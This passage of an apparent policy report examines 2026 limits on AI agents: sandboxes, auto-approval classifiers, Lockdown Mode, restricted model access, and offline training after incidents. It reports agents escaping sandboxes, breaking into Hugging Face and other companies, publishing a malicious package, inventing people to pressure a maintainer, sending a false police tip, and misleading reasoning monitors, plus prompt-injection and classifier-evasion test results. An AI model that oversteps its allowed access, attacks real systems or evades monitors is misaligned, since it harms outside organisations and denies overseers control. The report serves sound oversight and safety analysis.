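Yue's instruction was only text for the model to follow. When Codex needs approval to leave its sandbox, the software around the model holds the command until it is approved, so the limit still applies if the model loses or disregards an instruction. OpenClaw's users can build a similar barrier themselves, for instance by running the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with strict rules about what it can connect to. James Wilson, the technology editor of the security news show *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that far too many users don't bother.

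Some users have exposed their agents to outsiders as well. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that anyone on the internet could reach. Through a badly configured page, an intruder could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages, and could impersonate the owner to their contacts. This could also harm people who had written to the owner in confidence and had no say in how the agent was set up.

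A company that sells an agent can at least change the default for its customers in the next update. OpenClaw's code is open, so anyone can remove a limit its developers add and share the altered version.

### Letting a model approve the actions

Because users tire of approving actions, OpenAI and Anthropic have both handed most approvals to a model. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional mode of Codex in which a separate agent judges each request to leave the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions led to an interruption. Codex's requests to control other applications through the screen still go to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

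In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and later extended the default to every plan. In this mode, a classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

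Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through their coding tasks in a test environment, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

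The testers had less at stake than a programmer working on a real project, so real users probably do somewhat better than 13.6%. But they would have to do much better to match the classifier. The decline over a session is what you would expect from anyone answering the same question fifty times.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

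Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test prompt injection, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with the checks off, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the automated reviewer cut the success rate by about 70%. Trajectory Labs tested versions from July, without the safeguards in either company's own browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

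Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks designed to fool Anthropic's classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. They add that it offers no protection against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a request that looks innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. The sandbox therefore matters more as models become more capable. Claude Code's default, a classifier without a sandbox, looks like the weaker of the two arrangements against a deceptive model, but the stronger one when a tired user would approve everything.

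Anthropic also gains commercially from auto mode. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keen users adopt it first. A restriction usually slows customers down, but auto mode replaced one that slowed them down more. Anthropic could therefore improve safety and sell a faster product at the same time, which helps explain why it was willing to make auto mode the default.

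### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest consumer setting, is off by default. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations such as businesses, schools and hospitals, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It aims to stop prompt injection from leaking data by removing the features through which the data would leave, rather than by trying to recognise the attack as a classifier would.

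With the mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored pages, so requests never leave OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may not show images from the web and can't download files for analysis. Programs it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't contact the network. The mode also disables deep research, which compiles long reports from many web pages, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites. Personal accounts also lose live connections to some outside services. Users can still upload files and generate images.

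Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection itself. OpenAI acknowledges in *Lockdown Mode* that hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data can also still leak through apps that an organisation's administrator has left on. The mode has no effect on Codex, so a person who has locked down ChatGPT could still run a coding agent with full internet access.

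OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, which describes the same kind of search as a separate setting for organisations, warns that stored pages may be missing or out of date, and that results may not show when OpenAI saved them. A lawyer therefore can't rely on offline search to prove what a page contained on a certain day. It is still on by default for some regulated organisations, presumably because a leak would harm them more than an outdated page.

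OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional because it thinks most people don't need it. Personal users can also turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, who are more likely to be targeted and will accept a less useful product. For everyone else, it relies on its other safeguards and on warnings. A few features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser carry an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI plans to remove from each feature once it thinks the risk has fallen enough. The company admits that the industry hasn't yet fully dealt with some of the risks of network access, and argues that users should be able to decide whether to take them.

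That argument is reasonable when the user's own data is at stake, since the person who takes the risk also suffers the loss. It is less convincing when the data belongs to someone else, such as the patient records in a doctor's files or other people's emails in an ordinary inbox. The argument also assumes that users understand the risk well enough to choose, but people who have never heard of prompt injection are unlikely to look for a setting that protects against it.

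### Limits on who may use a model

Users and their employers control most of the limits described so far. A developer keeps more control when it decides who may use a model at all.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This arrangement is close to the top tier of the MAIAM proposal. A coding agent's sandbox and approval settings would have been little use against criminals, who would switch them off.

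*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had some basis for its caution, though the trend implied that other models would reach the same level within the year. On that estimate, a restricted release could give defenders a head start of several months.

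The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. This inconveniences most users less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer. It mainly affects people such as security engineers, whose honest questions can look like an attacker's, so they may get the weaker model when they most need the stronger one. The safeguards also have to recognise dangerous requests from their content, whereas under the April arrangement Anthropic chose in advance who could use the model.

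## Why did developers cut models off from the internet in training and testing in 2026?

Until July 2026, developers often protected outsiders less well from a model in testing than from the finished product, because cybersecurity testers switch off the classifiers that would normally block an attack. They do this to measure how much damage the model could do. Most of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With the classifiers off, safety depends on keeping the agent inside that network.

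At Anthropic, keeping models off the internet during testing mostly depended on someone having set up the test environment correctly. The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In April its security team had begun a company-wide effort that included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

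OpenAI had more layers of safeguards. It ran training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes and turned off internet access for some of them. It also used chain-of-thought monitoring, where software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This monitoring covered many of its largest training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff, but not the evaluations that went wrong in July.

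The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents live internet access as standard practice in its cybersecurity tests, so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would.

A single layer of protection can fail for months without anyone noticing. In January 2026, a Claude model attacked real organisations during a test that was supposed to be offline, and Anthropic didn't find out until August.

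### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It set up many of their tasks to block internet access and contact between agents. But agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July problems didn't grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff later decided that an evaluation could continue.

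On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents were online again.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset and took over part of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

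None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the automatic grader wanted more.

OpenAI suffered damage too, because agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or products. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

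OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI has since deployed monitoring that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI first responded by pausing research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a narrower route for code execution, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

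On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and paused any work with the model that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

### Access left open by mistake, and access given on purpose

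Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all of them the same day, when it saw signs that Claude might have been online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents, all in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

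In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the activity.

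Irregular's tests also caused problems for OpenAI, which disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website from a test environment that should have been offline (OpenAI, 2026).

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By 9 September, it had withdrawn that view. By then it had also found the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. It had also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test based on these cases, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

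A model that will attack real systems to finish an exercise makes every later mistake in a setting more dangerous. Anthropic therefore needs barriers that still hold after one mistake, in addition to closing the setting that was left open.

AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no barrier failed. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

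In the worst of these cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. As in the earlier date library example, where the contribution was honest, the check was a person reading the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases it was narrowly avoided.

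AISI staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It now requires a justification for giving an agent live internet access, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

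### OpenAI's offline training fails in September

By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web for frontier models in training. On 20 September, one of these models had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. After its search tool returned nothing useful, the model got past the network restriction. It sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including one for the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

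Twenty questions to a chatbot are much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they contradicted OpenAI's safety case. This was its written argument that the training was safe enough to go ahead, and it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

The monitoring worked fairly well. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese account of the incident, the monitoring system raised a top-level alert about 12 minutes after the first reply from outside, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* puts the alert at about 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it had. Someone stopped it by hand only after about two and a half hours.

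The rules OpenAI had announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to show that such an alert was false; otherwise, they were expected to pause the run. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, contrasted the delay with US lawmakers' efforts to require a "kill switch" for AI. A kill switch would not have helped much in this case unless it stopped the run faster than OpenAI did.

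OpenAI's review also found that agents had reached outside services before, and that the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of those cases. They had sometimes counted an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its request had gone out. Another monitor, meant to detect unusual network activity, had excluded this training environment.

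After an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company also abandoned the model involved, although training had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) attributes it to the failure of upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident.

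### Ordinary tasks cause trouble too

The July cases all came from hacking tests, so developers could have taken only those tests offline. Later disclosures showed that agents doing harmless tasks could also take actions their developers had not approved. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened both public and private files. The authorities said the agent had not viewed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems.

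Anthropic found similar cases when it looked beyond hacking tests. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing the practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

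The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after Claude sent it, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considers the real-world effect of all these cases minimal.

In most of these cases, live internet access was intentional, and the restriction was an instruction or a limit on one tool. On 9 October, Anthropic suspended live access in all its internal evaluations, moved some public tests offline and stopped using others. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*, Anthropic also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions, and says they blocked every reported case in testing. That is a weak test, because Anthropic already knew which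 cases the tools had to catch.

OpenAI announced its policy of offline training on 23 October. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it had already built the stored web by the time of the September incident, though some coverage presented the policy as a response to that incident. OpenAI added stronger containment after 20 September and restarted frontier training on 1 October, three weeks before the announcement.

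### How the new limits work

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any model-written code and for software that malicious model output could take over. Anthropic now runs its high-risk hacking tests in stronger isolation and has unreleased models look for ways out so that its engineers can close them.

After the September incident, OpenAI also added two independent blocks on the kind of access the model had gained, either of which should be enough by itself. Suppose each block has a gap on one day in 100. If the gaps are unrelated, both blocks will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If one engineer sets up both from the same mistaken list, they will tend to fail on the same days, and the second will add very little protection. The 1-in-10,000 estimate is also too low for an agent that is searching for gaps, as OpenAI's agents did for weeks.

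Models that train on the stored web still have browsers, code environments and software that operates a computer, but these connect to saved pages and simulated applications. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

Frontier models in training are still not completely cut off from the internet. Some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI had kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and had teams of its most capable hacking agents attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access. OpenAI then patched its software and tightened the network rules.

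OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes the monitors would notice. The monitors also noticed the September model, yet it stayed online for more than two hours, so the reassurance depends on OpenAI's ability to stop a run. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It also now uses large-scale attacks by its own agents to help decide whether training may proceed.

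OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for tool-using training and evaluation of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. It made a similar change after an internal model wrote that it was bypassing a security scanner, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The monitor now tracks where a whole session is heading, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to an escape.

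Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. In the September case, nobody would have had to stop the run by hand if such a classifier had recognised the action. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it might learn to avoid being caught.

A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that read it. When Anthropic tried such monitors on its old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The live blocking classifier reliably caught these incidents.

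The table compares the rules on live internet access that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had described by late October.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None for frontier models | Blocking classifier on higher-risk tasks; some paused for review | Not applicable |
| Its own evaluations | Says most don't need it | Suspended in all of them | Must be justified |
| Condition for wider access | Better safeguards | Evidence that safeguards and monitoring are reliable | A reason specific to the test |

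### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic's first four incidents happened in an outside company's environments, so securing Anthropic's own computers would not have prevented them. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows. The practices don't apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards.

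By default, a test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers should check the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation instead of trusting the original set-up. They should also let the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

Testers must then confirm that the task has a solution. Several of the incidents involved impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents were stuck on problems that no model had solved, and a faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 faulty practice tasks in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems, while the original model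 and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

Each prompt must specify which systems the agent may attack and which networks it may use. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first wording still clearly prohibits access if someone has left the connection open. A model that is told it has no access but finds that it can reach websites may conclude that they are simulated, as Claude said it did in Irregular's tests.

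A monitor given the limits of the exercise must watch the run and end it if the model exceeds them. For a test that needs live internet access, Anthropic says it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its limits.

These rules address the known failures well, but they also make the tests less realistic. A hacking test without internet access may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model, and a developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. AISI is trying to keep some realism by controlling which outside systems an agent can reach.

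### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

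At least four large developers had the same kind of accident within months, and an outside tester's mistake played a part in three of the cases. We can't tell from such a disclosure whether the company then cut its models off from the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their new limits in enough detail to compare, so they are the natural reference point for judging Google and Meta.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed a call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an industry-wide slowdown. A slowdown would give xAI more time to secure its sandboxes, but the endorsement isn't evidence of how xAI trains or tests its models.

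Many of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Training those models offline would protect outsiders only until release, because whoever downloads a model then decides what it can access. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities used in the Hugging Face break-in, so restricting internet access during training and testing would address a shrinking share of the risk from those models.

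The number of incidents a company has disclosed is also a poor measure of how safe its tests are. Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them, and its first search missed one. A company that keeps few transcripts or never searches them will have little to disclose.

### What moved the developers

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It also pointed to Astra, because its safety framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. That commitment explains the extra rules for Astra, but not the first restriction, a pause on runs that could execute code or reach the internet, which OpenAI says it imposed immediately after the Hugging Face incident.

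OpenAI's conduct before the broad pause is also evidence that its own view of the risk was not enough to prompt one. Its agents had been getting online since May, and in early July they disrupted one of its internal services. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. It paused broadly only after agents had broken into another company and that company had publicly reported the attack. This was partly because the people with the authority to stop the tests did not know what their colleagues had seen. Still, a company more worried about its agents reaching the internet would probably have made sure that such a report reached someone who could act on it.

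The harm to outsiders, a few hundred database rows and some stolen credentials, was real but limited. It could not by itself have justified OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to accept weeks of delay and move many staff to security work. Both companies were reacting to what a more capable model might do next, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". They also had their own property to protect, since an agent that can take over a research cluster could sabotage the company's experiments and perhaps steal its models.

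Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review. Without that review, the three organisations might never have learned who had broken into their systems. Anthropic then urged other developers to search their own records. After one company had admitted to a break-in, others could do so with less embarrassment, and any that stayed silent risked looking careless or dishonest if someone else found out.

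Governments were involved throughout, but it is harder to attribute the restrictions to them. OpenAI informed the US administration of its plan to delay Astra, and a White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that this disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. By then, OpenAI was already training offline and Anthropic had widened its own cut-off, so the directive can't have caused either decision. The companies may have acted partly to avoid stricter rules, since members of Congress were already working on a kill-switch bill in August.

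### What would end the restrictions

Neither company presents its cut-off as permanent. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't said what improvements would be enough. Anthropic will restore access in evaluations when it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, but it hasn't given a figure for how reliable they must be.

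A usable condition could be as simple as OpenAI requiring its monitors to catch all of a thousand staged escapes and the system to stop each run within a minute. In September, the alert would have come close to meeting a reasonable standard, but the shutdown would have fallen far short. Without a numerical threshold, a company under pressure to train faster can decide that its safeguards have become good enough, and outsiders will have little basis for disagreeing.

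Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked in September whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" and resume training quickly or find the root cause. OpenAI restarted within two weeks, but only after fixing the known weakness and searching for others. It admits that more capable models may find gaps that today's agents missed, so a sensible condition for restoring access would have to include retesting the safeguards with each new model.

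### Does offline training make worse agents?

Companies sell agents that book travel, fill in forms and use websites, so training them without the live web could make them worse at the job. OpenAI concedes that live access is useful for teaching these skills. On a saved page, prices don't change, tickets don't sell out and no confirmation code arrives. An agent that has practised only on copies may do badly when a real site behaves in a way that nobody simulated.

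OpenAI says training doesn't need the live internet. Training on copies of websites also has advantages besides safety. A copy stays the same between attempts, so a grader can tell whether the model has improved or the website has changed. The agent can also place a thousand test orders without affecting a real shop. But this works only if engineers keep the copies realistic, and popular websites change all the time. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of agents trained with and without live access, so the size of any loss in performance is unknown.

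Some people in the industry doubted that cutting models off was practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly every post he wrote about sandboxes drew five to ten replies telling the company to just unplug its models. He explained that training draws on many resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports both objections.

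OpenAI avoided Adler's objection by disconnecting the agents and leaving the researchers online. Staff can still work from anywhere, while the models can access only what the company provides. The engineer's objection has proved stronger, because OpenAI's agents found most of their routes to the internet in the services that training needs, and each new environment a researcher builds could leave another route open.

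Offline training could also make models less safe, because a model that has only practised on copies of websites may treat a real one as a copy too. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Customers will connect models trained offline to the live web as soon as they are released. Developers could reduce this danger by training models to act in a simulation as they would on a real site, and by withholding reward when a model does damage in the simulation, even if it finishes the task.

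## What do restrictions cost a developer?

A safety restriction can use up computing power, take staff away from other work, delay a model or make a product less useful. Nearly all the published figures on these burdens come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders have checked few of them. Both companies have reasons to overstate the burdens to impress regulators and to understate them to reassure investors.

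### Computing power

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, rather than training it. If a monitored agent uses 100 hours of chip time, the detectors and larger models that check its work use about 20 more. The overhead varies a lot by type of work.

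The effect on OpenAI's total computing bill depends on how much of its work it monitors. If monitored inference takes up 30% of its computing power, adding 20% to that share raises the total by 6%. If the share is 10%, the total rises by 2%. OpenAI didn't give the share, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so outsiders can't calculate the actual increase.

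Some press reports made the monitoring sound as if it used much more computing power than it does. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" spent on policing other models. That would be too high even if OpenAI monitored everything the cluster did, because 20 hours of monitoring for every 100 hours of work is 20 hours out of 120, or a sixth. A real cluster also spends much of its time adjusting weights, which isn't inference. A spokesperson said the cost belongs to internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers.

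Whether 20% is a lot depends partly on how much researchers value their agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports what the company's researchers said they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers are rough because the trade was hypothetical. But 30% of all a team's computing power is more than 20% of the part that OpenAI monitors, which suggests that researchers would much rather have monitored agents than none.

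### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published a broader figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week, and 12% of the computing used for research carried out by AI, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This 6% is unrelated to the 6% in the sum above. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to 13 to 20 July and lists the safety work as alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

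The figure probably understates the effort that goes into safety. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Some safety research also depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The week measured ended three days before Anthropic started searching its own tests for break-ins, so the figure excludes all the work that followed.

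The 6% also covers only research, so it leaves out the filters that screen customers' requests, which could be expensive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which these filters use 4% of a company's computing power, as much as all its non-capabilities research. The numbers are illustrative, but a figure that covers only research could miss much of the cost.

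The 6% figure may overstate what restrictions cost, though, because much alignment and interpretability research doesn't restrict anything. It is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities. It also can't be converted into a dollar amount. Wang and Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic says in its prospectus that safety efforts are "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, but doesn't disclose how much it spends on safety research.

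### Staff

The best staffing figure comes from Anthropic's security effort in the spring of 2026, when the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months on average (a guess), Anthropic gave up about 37 engineer-years of product work.

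Salaries probably cost Anthropic less than going a few months without adding features, since its customers could switch to a rival's coding agent. Anthropic hasn't estimated how much it lost from the pause.

Only part of this spending goes to restricting models. Anthropic restricted its models by tightening its sandboxes and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters. It also reduced the number of accounts with access to customer data and model weights, which a company with valuable secrets would need to do even if its models behaved perfectly.

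A second round of transfers came in the autumn. Dozens of Anthropic's employees have moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others are following, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the dozens who have already moved had worked on making models more capable. Their transfer therefore slows capability research as well as speeding up safety work. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

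OpenAI measures effort in documented workweeks, and those spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. They grew faster after the Hugging Face incident. Some of the increase came from new hires, who cost money but don't take anyone away from other projects. We can't work out how many people the increase represents without the number of workweeks at the start.

Once a monitoring system is running, it doesn't seem to need many people. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and its monitors sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. If each case took an hour, reviewing them would be little more than one full-time job. Most of the staff time seems to go into building the safeguards and fixing gaps in their coverage.

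### Delay

The companies' pauses differ in what stopped and what carried on, and some of them interrupted much less work than the headlines suggested.

| Developer | What it stopped or held back | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wide release of Mythos | February to June 2026, by Amodei's count | Use by selected organisations, from April |
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month, from April | Testing and repair of existing tasks |
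| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Other reinforcement learning |
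| OpenAI | Work with its most capable models using tools | Under two weeks for training, ending on 1 October | Work with weaker models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
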